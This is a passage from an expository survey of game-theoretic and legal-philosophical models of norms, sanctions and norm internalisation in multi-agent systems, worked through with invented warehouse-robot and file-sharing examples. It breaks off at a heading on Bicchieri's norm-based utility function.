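In a third, opposite example, a provider permits access in certain circumstances, but the central authority requires it to punish all access. The user wants the resource enough to accept the sanction, so it accesses the resource. The provider then sanctions the user for access that the provider itself permits, because the central authority would otherwise count the provider as a violator. Unlike in the warehouse with enough punishing agents, a correct prediction here leads to a violation and a sanction.

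Legal theorists have studied similar conflicts between authorities. Grossi and colleagues recall a story by Eugenio Bulygin in which a king, Rex, appoints a minister to make laws but does not let him change the king's own. If Rex permits hunting on Saturdays and the minister then bans it for the whole week, the ban has no effect on Saturdays. Like the minister, Boella and van der Torre's provider has no right to overrule the higher authority, but it controls the server, so it can enforce its ban if it is willing to face a sanction.

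### Choosing a norm in anticipation of violations

The file-sharing example took the norm and the sanction as given. In a norm-creation game, a legislator chooses them first, the subject then decides whether to comply, and the enforcer reacts last. The legislator has to predict both later moves.

Suppose the network has two kinds of members. Daytime members dislike slow downloads more than they dislike sharing. Overnight members hardly notice slow downloads and would accept them to avoid sharing, but they would share to keep their accounts. The legislator considers three versions of the sharing norm.

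| Sanction announced | Daytime members | Overnight members |
|---|---|---|
| None | Do not share | Do not share |
| Slow downloads | Share | Do not share, and get slow downloads |
| Expulsion, if the network carries it out | Share | Share |
| Expulsion, if the network prefers to keep its members | Do not share | Do not share |

Expulsion would be the legislator's best choice if the network could be relied on to expel violators. The network would satisfy condition 4 if it had the goal of expelling them, but it might have a more important goal of keeping its members. If the members know this, they will ignore the threat. Slow downloads are then the better sanction because the network is willing to impose them, even though they work on only some of the members.

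The members can also create the norm themselves. In a 2006 model, Boella and van der Torre distinguish negotiation over the social goal from negotiation over the obligations and their control system. The social goal concerns what the agents could gain from the norm. The members of the network might quickly agree that they all benefit if files are available, then argue at length about whether to slow violators' downloads or expel them.

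### Separating a law from its enforcement

This division also helps with the warehouse game, where the law that both robots return their tools was unstable in Tennenholtz's sense. The control system that Boella and van der Torre added in *Enforceable Social Laws* lets the designer keep such a law and look for sanctions to support it. The earlier fine of 9 makes this law stable if the authority always detects violations.

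Boella and van der Torre note that searching for a control system creates new computational problems, because the designer must now consider combinations of laws and control systems. Each control system also needs someone to operate it. According to Grossi and colleagues, Boella and van der Torre argue that the designer can avoid an endless series of enforcers if the enforcers control each other and do not cooperate. The second condition is hard to meet, since two inspectors who see each other every day could easily agree to overlook each other's lapses.

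Grossi and colleagues themselves take the norm as given and ask how a designer could make agents comply with it. They treat each way of implementing a norm as an operation that transforms one game into another. The game is again drawn as a tree with labelled violation states.

| Method | What the operation changes |
|---|---|
| Regimentation | Removes the moves that lead to a violation |
| Perfect enforcement | Changes the payoffs so that a lawful outcome pays more than any violation |
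| Enforcers | Adds a move in which another agent punishes or rewards the subject |
| Norm change | Changes which states count as violations |

They also describe a more flexible form of regimentation called a retarded precondition, under which the system lets an agent act, checks the result, and undoes the action if the result is unacceptable. Databases do something similar when they accept an update provisionally and reverse it if it conflicts with another. In a dice game, this method makes it possible to prevent sixes by cancelling them after the throw, instead of forbidding throws altogether. It works only for actions that the system can undo, which excludes a robot crashing into a shelf.

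Perfect enforcement requires that at least one lawful outcome gives the subject more than any outcome in which it commits a violation. If the subject makes all the moves, as in the robot arm example, this is enough for a rational subject to comply. With several players, the subject may be able to reach that outcome only if another player cooperates. If it doesn't expect that cooperation, it could still prefer a violation. Grossi and colleagues acknowledge that games with more players call for a solution concept such as subgame perfection.

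When an enforcer applies the sanctions, its own incentives matter. One model is a game in which the subject either complies with the norm or violates it, and the enforcer either responds correctly, by rewarding compliance and punishing violations, or does the reverse. Each cell lists the subject's payoff first.

| | Enforcer responds wrongly | Enforcer responds correctly |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject violates the norm** | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
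| **Subject complies** | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

The enforcer gets 1 for responding correctly and 0 for responding wrongly, so it responds correctly whatever the subject does. The subject then gets 1 by complying and 0 by violating the norm. In the only Nash equilibrium, the subject complies and the enforcer responds correctly.

The weakness is that the enforcer needs a higher payoff for doing its job than for neglecting it, and ensuring this takes another norm and possibly another enforcer. Grossi and colleagues conclude that this series can end only if, at some level, the designer regiments every norm or enforces it automatically. Brafman and Tennenholtz's solution does this, since its hardwired punishing agents cannot break the norm that requires them to punish.

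An existing enforcer also makes it easy to introduce new rules. If the network redefines sharing as offering at least 100 files instead of one, the software that slows violators' downloads will apply the new standard with no other change. Grossi and colleagues give a more troubling example, in which a designer wants to guarantee that an agent is punished. He only has to label the agent's lawful move a violation too, and an enforcer with an incentive to punish violators will punish the agent whichever move it makes.

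Nils Bulling and Mehdi Dastani turned the question of whether a norm will work into one that a computer can check. In *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design* (2011), they modelled an environment with norms and sanctions and asked whether agents that follow their own preferences will behave as the designer wants. This applies mechanism design, the branch of game theory that studies how to choose a game's rules so that self-interested players produce a desired result. The paper provides definitions and small examples, and leaves a full logical analysis for later work.

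The extended version, *Norm-based mechanism design* (2016), shows that the problems are computationally hard, though about as hard as known related problems. A naive search illustrates the difficulty. With 20 possible rules, each of which the designer can adopt or leave out, the designer has to work out what the agents would do under each of 1,048,576 sets of rules. The paper also introduces an executable language for specifying environments, so that designers can study how programs behave with and without norms.

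### What the change of model costs

Brafman and Tennenholtz could tell the warehouse designer that 53 punishing agents among 100 are too few and 54 are enough. Boella and van der Torre's model has no counterpart to this result. It has no population in which some agents punish and others don't, and it ranks outcomes without measuring how much worse one is than another. It can represent a member who prefers sharing to slow downloads, but it cannot predict whether that member would still share if the network checked only one member in four.

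Suppose two members would each lose 3 units of payoff by sharing, while with slow downloads the first would lose 10 and the second 4. Both rank slow downloads as worse than sharing, so the two members are identical in the qualitative model. If they maximise expected utility, however, the network has to detect more than 30 per cent of violations to make the first member share, and more than 75 per cent to make the second share.

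The loss matters less when the dispute is about what counts as a violation or who may punish it. The warehouse designer's threshold does not help a provider that has to decide whether to obey the central authority, or a robot's owner who claims that a report was false. A designer can use both models, with the six conditions to state the norm and payoffs to calculate how often to check. But the designer would have to estimate those payoffs, and in the last example the rankings of the network's members are not enough to decide whether to check for 30 or 75 per cent of violations.

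## Why a utility maximiser obeys only out of fear of the sanction

Boella and van der Torre object that agents in Brafman and Tennenholtz's model obey a norm only out of fear of the sanction. Fear here means that the agent expects a lower payoff after a violation, so a robot need not feel anything. A member of the file-sharing network shares its files because it expects slow downloads otherwise, and the newcomer in the warehouse returns its tools because it expects to meet punishing agents.

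The objection has three premises.

1. Obeying the norm costs the agent something.
2. The agent chooses between actions only by their expected payoff to itself.
3. The norm affects that payoff only through the punishing agents.

The agent will therefore deviate if too few agents punish, and when it does comply, it does so because of the threat. In the warehouse, 54 punishing agents among 100 possible partners were just enough to make the newcomer comply. If one of the 54 breaks down and the designer replaces it with a robot that conforms but doesn't punish, the newcomer stops returning its tools, even though the rule hasn't changed.

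Brafman and Tennenholtz might not mind that agents obey only out of fear of the sanction. They wanted to make deviation irrational, and a designer who gets his drill back has little reason to ask why. Obedience from fear is a more serious problem for anyone who wants the model to explain what norms are, and it also has consequences that the designer will eventually notice.

### What the designer has to live with

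A utility maximiser treats a sanction as a price. Suppose an authority fines robots 9 for leaving a tool lying about. Leaving it usually gains a robot 8, so the robot puts the tool away. When an urgent delivery makes skipping the return trip worth 15, the robot leaves the tool and pays the fine. In his 1984 article "Prices and Sanctions", the legal economist Robert Cooter distinguished a price, which people pay for doing something permitted, from a sanction, which they suffer for doing something forbidden. The robot's calculation is the same in both cases.

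Treating a fine as a price isn't always bad. A robot that finds the tool missing gets −10 instead of 2, a loss of 12. If the fine were 12, the other robot would leave its tool only when it gained more from doing so than its partner lost, which would raise the sum of their payoffs. But the designer may want some rules to hold without exception, such as a rule against ramming inspectors. A utility maximiser will always follow such a rule only if the expected penalty is larger than anything it could gain by breaking it. People sometimes treat fines as prices too, as parents at some Israeli day-care centres seem to have done when they were fined for arriving late.

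An undetected violation carries no fine. Suppose the fine is 20 and cameras record half of all meetings, so the average expected fine is 10, more than the gain of 8 from a violation. If the cameras cover only the front of the warehouse and the robot knows this, it will return its tools at the front and never at the back. Deterrence therefore requires both a high average rate of detection and a robot that cannot tell which meetings the authority is watching.

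An agent also stops complying once it knows that it can no longer be punished. With 54 punishing agents, a robot that knows its departure date does best to obey at every meeting until the last and leave its tool lying about at that one, because nobody can punish it afterwards. A long record of obedience is therefore no evidence that a robot will obey on its last day.

Finally, the content of the norm matters to the agent only through how much payoff it loses by obeying and what the punishing agents react to. This becomes a problem in cases the designer did not foresee. Suppose robots start using spare battery packs, but the rule mentions only tools. Somebody who understood the rule's purpose would program a robot to return the batteries too, because the next robot will need them. A designer who only maximises his robot's payoff would want to know whether the punishing agents respond to missing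 batteries.

### Holmes's bad man and Hart's reply

Legal philosophers have argued about much the same agent. In the lecture "The Path of the Law" (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised students who wanted to know only the law to look at it as a bad man would. Such a man "cares only for the material consequences" that his knowledge of the law lets him predict. To him, a duty to keep a contract means that he will have to pay damages if he breaks it. Holmes also asked what difference this man would see between a fine and a tax on the same act.

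Holmes used the bad man to stop students from confusing legal duties with moral ones, not to recommend his way of life. He thought that somebody with no interest in morality would show them the difference. The newcomer's designer is a bad man in this sense, and the inequality that gives the required number of punishing agents is a precise version of his prediction.

H. L. A. Hart replied to theories of this kind in *The Concept of Law* (1961). If a gunman orders someone to hand over his money, we might say that the victim was obliged to do so, but not that he had an obligation. A man may have an obligation to report for military service even though he has fled the country or bribed the police and will certainly escape punishment. If the obligation were only a prediction of punishment, it would have ended once he was safe from punishment.

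Hart thought that predictive theories leave out the internal point of view, which people take when they accept a rule as a standard for their own conduct and for criticising others. Somebody watching a street might notice that cars usually stop when the light turns red. For the drivers, the red light is a reason to stop and to criticise a driver who doesn't. Hart also asked why the law should be any less concerned with the "puzzled man", who is willing to do what the law requires if he is told what it is. A puzzled designer in the warehouse needs to know where the tools go, and doesn't need to know how many agents punish.

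None of this shows that a utility maximiser has any other motive for obeying. Hart accepted that every society probably contains people who consider its rules only when they expect trouble for breaking them. He even allowed for a legal system in which ordinary citizens obey from any motive, as long as the officials accept the rules by which they identify and apply the law. The warehouse resembles this case. Its newcomers can all be bad men because the punishing agents, who do the officials' work, have their behaviour built in.

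### When obeying costs nothing

Some of the most familiar norms are exceptions to the premise that obeying a norm leaves an agent worse off than breaking it. If everyone else drives on the right, a driver who wants to avoid a crash will also drive on the right, whether or not the police are watching.

In *On the emergence of social conventions*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997) present a coordination game alongside a prisoner's dilemma. In the coordination game, both agents get 1 if they choose the same action and −1 if they don't. They define a convention as a social law that leaves each agent only one strategy. They call a law rational if it improves on what agents could get without it, and one way to judge this is by the highest payoff an agent can guarantee itself.

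| | Coordination game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff an agent can guarantee itself without the law | −1 | −2 |
| Payoff when both obey the law | 1 | 1 |
| Payoff from breaking the law alone | −1 | 3 |

By this standard, the convention of choosing the same action and the convention of cooperating in the dilemma are both rational. But Shoham and Tennenholtz asked which laws agents should accept if a central authority guaranteed that everyone complied. Without that guarantee, an agent that breaks the law alone loses 2 in the coordination game but gains 2 in the dilemma, as the last row shows. A utility maximiser could therefore sensibly vote for both laws and then obey only the one for the coordination game.

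In the coordination game, keeping right is the better choice whenever more than half of the other drivers do so. Drivers therefore follow the norm because they expect others to. An announcement may be enough to establish the norm, and even that may be unnecessary. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that, in one class of games, agents eventually reach a rational convention if each keeps choosing the strategy that has earned it the most so far.

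The consequences that troubled the warehouse designer don't arise here. Driving on the wrong side is dangerous even if nobody reports it, and drivers would still keep right the day after the traffic police disbanded. The content of the norm also matters, since a driver has to know whether to keep right or left.

Villatoro, Sen and Sabater-Mir, in *Of Social Norms and Sanctioning*, call norms of this sort conventional norms. They contrast them with essential norms, which apply where an individual's interests conflict with those of the group. This is a useful distinction, but their own model of collective action shows that a conflict need not exist for every member. Let a shared good be worth *V* to each member, let contributing cost *c*, and let one member's contribution produce a share *p* of the good. A member then gains *pV* − *c* by contributing, whether or not the others contribute. (Villatoro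 and colleagues list two conditions under which the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, but both reduce to *pV* ≤ *c*.)

Suppose several firms share an aisle that their robots must keep clear. A clear aisle is worth 20 to each firm, and helping to clear it costs a firm 3. A small firm whose robots do a twentieth of the work gains only 1 from its own help, so it leaves the job to others unless somebody penalises it. A firm with larger robots that do a fifth of the work for the same cost gains 4, so it helps without any threat. The objection that a utility maximiser obeys only out of fear of the sanction therefore holds for the small firm but not the large one, although both are under the same norm.

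The result can also depend on how the contributions add up. Villatoro and colleagues report a formula in which the level of the good is 1 − (*D*/*N*)^*F*, where *D* of the *N* members fail to contribute. If *F* is below 1, the last contributions raise the level most, as with an aisle that stays blocked until somebody removes the last obstacle. Suppose there are 20 firms and *F* is 1/2. If 19 firms help, the twentieth raises the level from about 0.78 to 1 by helping, which is worth 4.47 to it, more than the cost of 3. If one of the other 19 stops helping, the twentieth firm's contribution is worth only 1.85 to it, less than the cost. A utility maximiser therefore helps without a sanction as long as every other firm helps, but stops if even one of them does.

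### How many norms are conventions

If most norms were conventions, the objection would matter little. *Beyond Homo Economicus* (Anderson, 2000) reviews the political theorist Russell Hardin's argument that organisations run largely on conventions. Members of the United States Congress, for example, work through its committees because replacing the committee system would take any of them too much effort, even when it blocks laws that the majority wants.

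Anderson replies that this explains how members of Congress pass laws but not why they bother. A purely self-interested member could collect the salary and do nothing. If the threat of losing the next election prevents this, we still need to explain why self-interested voters would take the trouble to vote. Setting up an organisation's rules also takes effort and explicit agreement, so its founders must have solved a collective-action problem before the convention could help them.

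These are good replies to the claim that conventions explain the whole organisation, but they don't show that its procedures need sanctions. A member who wants to pass a bill already has a reason to send it to the right committee. This leaves unexplained only why the member wants to do the work. An organisation probably contains both conventions and norms that need sanctions, and the same job can involve both.

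### Laws that agents have no reason to break

Tennenholtz's stable social laws also work without sanctions, and can do so in games where agents want to do different things. But they assume that an agent judges each strategy by its worst result, which changes the premise about how the agent chooses.

Leaving an agent some freedom can make a law more stable. Tennenholtz proved that some games have no stable convention but do have a stable social law that allows several actions. The example below uses invented payoffs but works the same way as the game in his proof. Each of two robots either stores its spare parts on shelf A or shelf B, or raids one of the shelves for the other robot's parts. The table shows one robot's payoff.

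| | Other robot stores on A | Other robot stores on B |
|---|---|---|
| **Stores on either shelf** | 1 | 1 |
| **Raids shelf A** | 5 | −1 |
| **Raids shelf B** | −1 | 5 |

The designer wants to guarantee both robots 1, but a robot that loses its parts gets less than that, and if both go raiding, each gets 0. If he assigns each robot a shelf, the other knows where to look and gains 4 by raiding it. If he forbids raids but lets each robot choose its shelf, a raider may find the shelf empty and get −1. A robot that looks only at the worst case therefore obeys the law, even though nobody would punish a raid.

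An expected-utility maximiser that thinks the other robot is equally likely to use either shelf will prefer to raid, because a raid is worth 2 on average and obeying is worth 1. Boella and van der Torre's objection therefore still applies to this agent. But when robots are free to choose a shelf, a smaller fine is enough to deter raids. If the authority detects every raid, the fine must be above 1, whereas with assigned shelves it would have to be above 4.

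Tennenholtz obtained similar results for agents that try to keep their regret small, where regret is how much more an agent could have got had it known the other agent's choice. In the example, a robot that stores its parts has a regret of at most 4, which is what it could have gained by raiding. A robot that raids the wrong shelf has a regret of 6, so this kind of agent also obeys.

He also found that some games have no stable social law. In his example, each agent has two actions, and for any pair the designer prescribes, at least one agent gains by switching. Allowing both actions doesn't help, because one of them guarantees an agent more than the other. Even when stable laws exist, finding one is NP-complete in general. The search becomes manageable if one agent has far fewer strategies than the other. For example, with 10 strategies for one agent and 1,000 for the other, a computer can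 check all 1,023 ways of restricting the first agent and, for each, work out a suitable restriction on the second.

### Agents that choose whether to comply

*Normative System Games* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2007) models the decision to comply as a game in which nobody applies sanctions. It represents a system as a set of states with possible moves between them, and a norm as a list of forbidden moves. Each agent decides whether to comply before entering the system. The forbidden moves then become unavailable only to agents that comply.

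Each agent has a list of goals in order of importance, and its utility is the position of the most important goal the system guarantees. These numbers only rank outcomes for one agent, so one cannot add them or compare them between agents.

In the running example, two agents share a resource that only one can hold at a time. The holder can keep it or pass it on. A norm requires the holder to pass it on at every step. The table shows each agent's gain in utility over having no norm, listing agent 1 first.

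| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 complies** | (2, 2) | (0, 3) |
| **Agent 1 does not comply** | (3, 0) | (0, 0) |

If both agents comply, each can be sure of getting the resource again and again. An agent that defects while the other complies can be just as sure of this, and can also keep the resource for as long as it likes each time. Both agents are better off with the norm than without it, a property Ågotnes and colleagues call individual rationality, but neither has a reason to comply if the other does.

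Universal compliance is the only outcome in the table that is not a Nash equilibrium. If agent 1 complies and agent 2 does not, agent 1 gains nothing by deviating too, so the two can remain in an outcome where agent 1 follows the norm and only agent 2 benefits. In the warehouse prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, an agent that complies alone does better by deviating.

Ågotnes and colleagues call a norm a Nash implementation if everyone complying with it is an equilibrium. A utility maximiser that expects the others to comply needs no sanction to follow such a norm. A computer can check quickly whether a given norm has this property, but deciding whether any such norm exists is NP-complete, even with two agents. Deciding whether any norm benefits everyone is also NP-complete, even with one agent.

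A stable norm can still leave every agent worse off than no norm would. With the utilities that Ågotnes and colleagues list for their example, the opposite rule, that the holder must never pass the resource on, is also a Nash implementation. An agent that breaks it gives the other agent a chance to get the resource but gains nothing for itself. Yet each agent has a utility of 0 under this rule, compared with 4 under no norm. A designer who looked only for norms that need no enforcement might choose it.

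### Norms as shared signals

A norm can also help agents by specifying whose turn it is. Suppose two robots reach a junction at the same time, and each can go or wait. The payoffs are again invented, and agent 1's is listed first.

| | Agent 2 goes | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 goes** | (−10, −10) | (2, 0) |
| **Agent 1 waits** | (0, 2) | (−1, −1) |

Either robot going while the other waits is an equilibrium, but the robots have no way to settle which one goes. If they choose at random, the only equilibrium is for each to go with probability 3/13. They then collide in about 5 per cent of meetings, and each gets an average payoff of −0.77.

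A traffic light solves the problem by showing green to one robot and red to the other, with equal odds. A robot that sees red expects the other to go, so it would get −10 by going and 0 by waiting. A robot that sees green expects the other to wait, so it would get 2 by going and −1 by waiting. Both do best by obeying, and each averages 1 with no collisions. Robert Aumann introduced this idea in 1974 as correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, agents receive signals from a common source, and none gains by ignoring its own signal while the others follow theirs. Herbert Gintis argued in *The Bounds of Reason* (2009) that social norms coordinate people in this way.

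Without a camera, the robot stops at a red light only if it expects enough traffic. Let *h* be the probability that another robot is coming when the light is red. Going through yields 2 − 12*h* on average, and waiting yields −(1 − *h*), since the robot wastes its time if nobody comes. A utility maximiser therefore goes through whenever *h* is below 3/13, or about 23 per cent. At a junction this quiet, it stops only if there is a camera.

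The camera isn't always worth having. Going through changes the two robots' combined payoff by 3 − 25*h* on average, so it does more good than harm when *h* is below 12 per cent. A sanction is useful when *h* is between 12 and 23 per cent, because the robot then gains by ignoring the light but the other robot loses more than the first gains.

No signal could replace the punishing agents in the original warehouse game. Leaving the tool lying about gives a robot at least 5 more units of utility whatever the other robot does, so a robot that received the signal "return it" would gain by ignoring it. A signal can help agents choose between equilibria, but it cannot make an outcome an equilibrium if each agent has a better action regardless of what the others do.

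### Reputation and disapproval

The last premise, that the norm affects an agent's payoff only through punishment, seems too narrow. A robot known for leaving tools about may lose customers, and many people dislike being called rule-breakers even if nothing else happens. In Boella and van der Torre's own example, a provider obeyed the central authority because it didn't want to count as a violator.

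Reputation does little to answer the objection. The robot's owner loses money if customers leave, much as he would if an authority fined him, and he needs to fear this only if customers find out about the violation. A dislike of being called a violator works the same way. If the label lowers an agent's payoff by 20 units, a fine of 20 units imposed equally often would produce the same behaviour.

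A better test is whether the agent would comply if it were certain that nobody would know. An agent that complies to protect its reputation would not, while one that dislikes breaking the rule itself still would, but then following the norm is already one of the things it wants.

Disapproval avoids the problem of getting someone to take on the burden of punishing, because people often disapprove without trying to and lose nothing by it. Anderson discusses a model of this kind by the economist Robert Sugden, who asks why a passenger standing in a crowded train doesn't take the seat of someone who has gone to the toilet. He answers that both the person who left the seat and the other passengers would resent it, and that people feel uneasy when others resent them.

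Anderson objects that the passenger presumably shares these feelings. If he would resent another person for taking the seat, he should reproach himself for taking it, and so has a reason to leave it alone even if nobody is looking. She concludes that whatever motivates people to sanction others also gives them a direct reason to comply. Sanctions can only add to that motive, because without it nobody would have established the norm.

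Anderson seems right that disapproval comes from people who accept the norm, but their reason to comply may still be too weak to make them comply. Suppose a robot's owner values upholding the tool rule at 3 units. He would gladly give up 1 unit to report someone else's violation, but he would not give up a gain of 8 to return his own tool. If many owners are like him, each obeys mainly because the others would report him. The sanctions depend on people who accept the norm, but they can make those people give up much more to comply than they would otherwise.

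Her argument is also weaker when those who enforce the norm never have to follow it. Villatoro and colleagues cite the sociologist James Coleman's example of the norm that children should be seen and not heard. Adults benefit from it and enforce it, but only children have to keep quiet. An adult's wish for peace explains why he scolds a noisy child but gives the child no reason to be quiet. The punishing agents in the warehouse raise a similar difficulty. Their designer built in both their obedience and their punishing, so neither has to come from accepting the norm.

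Disapproval, unlike a fine, depends on what people think of the norm. Anderson finds it absurd that everyone would keep enforcing a norm that everyone considered harmful. She allows that this can happen while people are mistaken about each other's opinions, and cites Timur Kuran's account of how Communist rule in Eastern Europe collapsed once it became common knowledge that hardly anyone believed in it. The robots that had to repaint themselves every day could sustain their pointless rule for as long as their programs punished every lapse. Among people, a norm's content matters at least to its enforcers, even if the person they are watching cares only about being caught.

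Boella and van der Torre's objection therefore holds when an agent cares only about its own payoff and would gain by breaking a norm that everybody else keeps. This covers returning tools, sharing files and the small firm's share of the work in the aisle, but not keeping to the right or stopping at a busy junction. The wording of a rule is not enough to tell which group it belongs to, because such an agent has its own reason to stop at a red light at noon, when the junction is busy, but would gain by driving through at three in the morning, when it is empty.

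## Models of agents that follow a norm for its own sake

Some agents would stop at a red light at three in the morning, even with nobody coming or watching. To account for such agents, Boella and van der Torre distinguish three types. A selfish agent considers only how obeying or breaking a norm would affect its own goals. A respectful agent obeys a norm because it is a norm, even if no sanction follows. A norm-internalising agent has adopted the norm's aim as one of its own goals, and would pursue that aim even if nobody had issued a rule.

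Respectful agents and norm-internalising agents behave alike as long as the rule serves its aim. Suppose the aim of the tool rule is that the next robot finds working equipment on the shelf.

| Situation | Selfish robot | Respectful robot | Norm-internalising robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drill, enough punishing agents | Returns it | Returns it | Returns it |
| Working drill, no punishing agents | Leaves it | Returns it | Returns it |
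| Battery pack, which the rule doesn't mention | Leaves it | Leaves it | Returns it |
| Broken drill, which the rule says to put on the shelf | Shelves it if enough agents punish | Shelves it | Takes it to be repaired |

Most designers would want the norm-internalising robot to handle the battery pack and the broken drill. But it is harder to predict, because it acts on its own interpretation of the rule's purpose. If it expects the next job to be at the far end of the warehouse, it may leave the drill there, while another robot looks for it on the shelf.

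### Obedience as the proper motive

Castelfranchi (2013) argues in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing* that whoever issues a norm asks for a motive as well as an action. His ideal is the respectful agent, who obeys from a sense of duty or because they recognise the authority behind the norm. He considers obeying to avoid a sanction, internal or external, second best, and argues that an agent that conforms by accident does not satisfy the norm at all.

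He builds this on goal-adoption, in which one agent comes to have a goal because it believes another agent has it. It may do so out of altruism, for payment, or because both need the same result. In a stronger form, which he calls adhesion, the agent adopts the goal partly because the other wants it to. Obeying a norm is adhesion to a request that applies to everyone in a class, out of respect for the authority that made it. A robot that puts its drill on the shelf only because its charging point is there has conformed to the tool rule but hasn't obeyed it.

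Castelfranchi's example of a right shows why the motive might matter. A pregnant woman on a bus thinks she has a right to another passenger's seat. If he gets up because the bus has reached his stop, or out of pity, out of fear or for two dollars, she has the seat, but he hasn't acknowledged her right. His motive also affects what she owes him afterwards, since she should be grateful if he acted from pity but owes him nothing if he acknowledged a right.

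This is persuasive for two people on a bus, but less so for many other rules. A tax office that receives the full amount on time has no complaint against a taxpayer who paid only out of fear. Castelfranchi could correctly reply that the motive affects how likely and how ready people are to comply next time. But then the tax office would care about motives only because they affect payments, which is a weaker claim than saying the norm itself requires a certain motive.

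### Designing for the extreme types

When a designer opens the warehouse to outsiders, few of them will have a single motive for complying. A robot's owner may respect rules in general, care somewhat about the next user and also worry about fines. Boella and van der Torre design only for the extreme types, arguing that a norm that is effective for each extreme is also effective for the mixtures. If they are right, the designer needs to check only three types.

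Their claim holds in the simplest case, where a mixed agent's utility is a weighted average of the three types' utilities and the agent can only return the tool or leave it. If each type gets more utility from returning it, the mixed agent does too, whatever the weights.

It can fail when there is more than one way to comply. Suppose the rule requires robots to put tools on either of two shelves at opposite ends of an aisle. Shelf A is close to the robot that has finished with the tool, and shelf B is close to the robot that will need it next. A bench stands halfway between the shelves, but leaving tools there breaks the rule. The payoffs below are invented and include a fine for using the bench.

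| | Shelf A | Bench | Shelf B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish robot | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Norm-internalising robot | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Robot that gives both concerns equal weight | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The selfish robot uses shelf A and the norm-internalising robot uses shelf B, so both comply. The mixed robot breaks the rule by using the bench, because the bench is a good compromise between its two concerns. A higher fine would make it comply, but a designer who had tested only the two extremes wouldn't know that the fine needed to be higher.

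A norm can also fail when selfish and respectful agents share a population. Two patient selfish robots can keep the tool rule by threatening never to cooperate again after a violation, and two respectful robots keep it without any threat. But a selfish robot paired with a respectful one leaves its tools about and gets 10 every time, because its partner returns tools whatever happens. An authority that fines every violator, as Boella and van der Torre's normative agent can, prevents this failure because the fine doesn't depend on how the victim responds.

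So the extremes are a sensible place to start testing, but they don't guarantee the result for everything in between.

### Two repairs that Boella and van der Torre reject

The uncontrolled agents in Brafman and Tennenholtz's model of social laws obey only to avoid the sanction. Boella and van der Torre considered two ways to represent a respectful agent without changing the model, and rejected both.

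One way to model a newcomer that follows a norm for its own sake is to give it the utility function of a punishing agent. Punishing agents return their tools, so the newcomer will too, but it will also start to police others. In the example where a robot could block a violator's way out, blocking lowered the robot's payoff from −10 to −12. A utility function that makes blocking rational must therefore add more than 2 for it, and a newcomer with this function will block exits as well as return tools. An agent can respect a norm without policing others, just as somebody who always buys a train ticket may never confront passengers who travel without one.

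Among people, though, following a norm and enforcing it often go together. Setman and Kelly (2020) write that humans tend from an early age to identify, adopt and enforce the norms of their communities. Castelfranchi argues that because a norm applies to a whole class of agents, somebody who adopts its goal wants everyone in the class to comply, and so also watches what the others do. That wish may usually come with the norm, but acting on it can make a person worse off, and some people who follow a rule leave its enforcement to others. A model should therefore let compliance and enforcement vary separately, which it cannot do if both come from one copied utility function.

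The other repair changes the newcomer's beliefs but not its utility function. Suppose only 30 of the other 100 robots punish. Deviating would earn an average of 5.5 per meeting, while complying would earn 2. A newcomer that wrongly believes 60 of them punish expects to earn only 1 from deviating, so it complies.

Boella and van der Torre object that this repair doesn't explain obedience where punishment is low or absent. If an authority fines violators 5 and a robot gains 8 by leaving a tool, the robot comes out 3 ahead even when it is certain to be fined, so no mistake about the number of inspectors could make it comply. The repair also makes respect for norms depend on ignorance. The respectful robot would be a selfish one that is misinformed about the number of punishing agents, and it would stop returning its tools if it learned the true number.

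### A cost for breaking the norm

To model an agent that follows a norm for its own sake, economists usually change the agent's payoffs. The simplest version subtracts a fixed amount whenever the agent breaks the norm, whether or not anybody finds out. This amount might represent guilt or shame in a person, while in a robot it is a number that the designer has written into the program.

In the warehouse, a newcomer gained 8 − 15*x* on average by deviating, where *x* is the share of punishing agents among its possible partners and the other partners conform. An inner penalty of *t* reduces this gain to 8 − *t* − 15*x*, so the newcomer complies if *x* is above (8 − *t*)/15.

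| Inner cost of leaving a tool | Share of punishing agents needed | Punishing agents needed among 100 others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | more than 8/15 | 54 |
| 2 | more than 6/15 | 41 |
| 4 | more than 4/15 | 27 |
| 6 | more than 2/15 | 14 |
| above 8 | none | 0 |

An inner cost of 4 therefore halves the number of punishing agents needed, and a cost above 8 makes them unnecessary when partners conform. However, the designer can rely on fewer punishing agents only if he knows that newcomers have this cost. If he has installed only 27 and one newcomer in ten is selfish, the selfish newcomers will deviate.

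López-Pérez (2008), in *Aversion to norm-breaking*, makes the cost depend on what the other players do. He defines a norm as a rule that picks out, at every point where a player might have to move, one or more of the available actions as the right ones. His model has two types of player. A selfish player's utility is its material payoff, which in a laboratory game is the money it earns. A principled player has internalised the norm, and its utility *u* is

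- *x* if it kept the norm
- *x* − *γr* if it broke the norm.

Here *x* is the player's material payoff, and *r* is the number of players who kept the norm, including any who never had to move. The positive number *γ* measures how strongly the player has internalised the norm. López-Pérez interprets the cost as shame, which is worse when nobody else breaks the norm.

When two robots meet, a principled robot that leaves its tool while its partner returns one gets 10 − *γ*. If both leave their tools, *r* is 0 and each gets the usual −5. With *γ* = 9, the principled robot's utilities are as follows.

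| | Partner returns its tool | Partner leaves its tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot returns its tool** | 2 | −10 |
| **Robot leaves its tool** | 1 | −5 |

The robot now does best by copying its partner. If it can't tell what its partner will do, it returns its tools as long as it expects fewer than one in six partners to leave theirs. A robot with a fixed inner cost of 9 would return its tools even if everybody else left theirs, because returning them would give it −10 and leaving them would give it −14.

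The difference also affects how many punishing agents the designer needs. The figure of 27 is correct only if the newcomer bears its inner cost of 4 in every meeting, including those where a punishing agent leaves its own tool lying about in response. If such a response counts as breaking the norm, *r* is 0 in those meetings and the newcomer bears no inner cost. The required share then rises from 4/15 to 4/11, so the designer needs 37 punishing agents.

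López-Pérez's shame parameter *γ* is the same for every breach, so leaving a screwdriver on the floor causes as much shame as blocking a fire exit with a forklift. He calls this an extreme simplification. To represent policing, he adds the anger that players who kept a norm feel at those who broke it. This separates obedience from punishment, which Boella and van der Torre's first repair did not do.

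### Bicchieri's norm-based utility function

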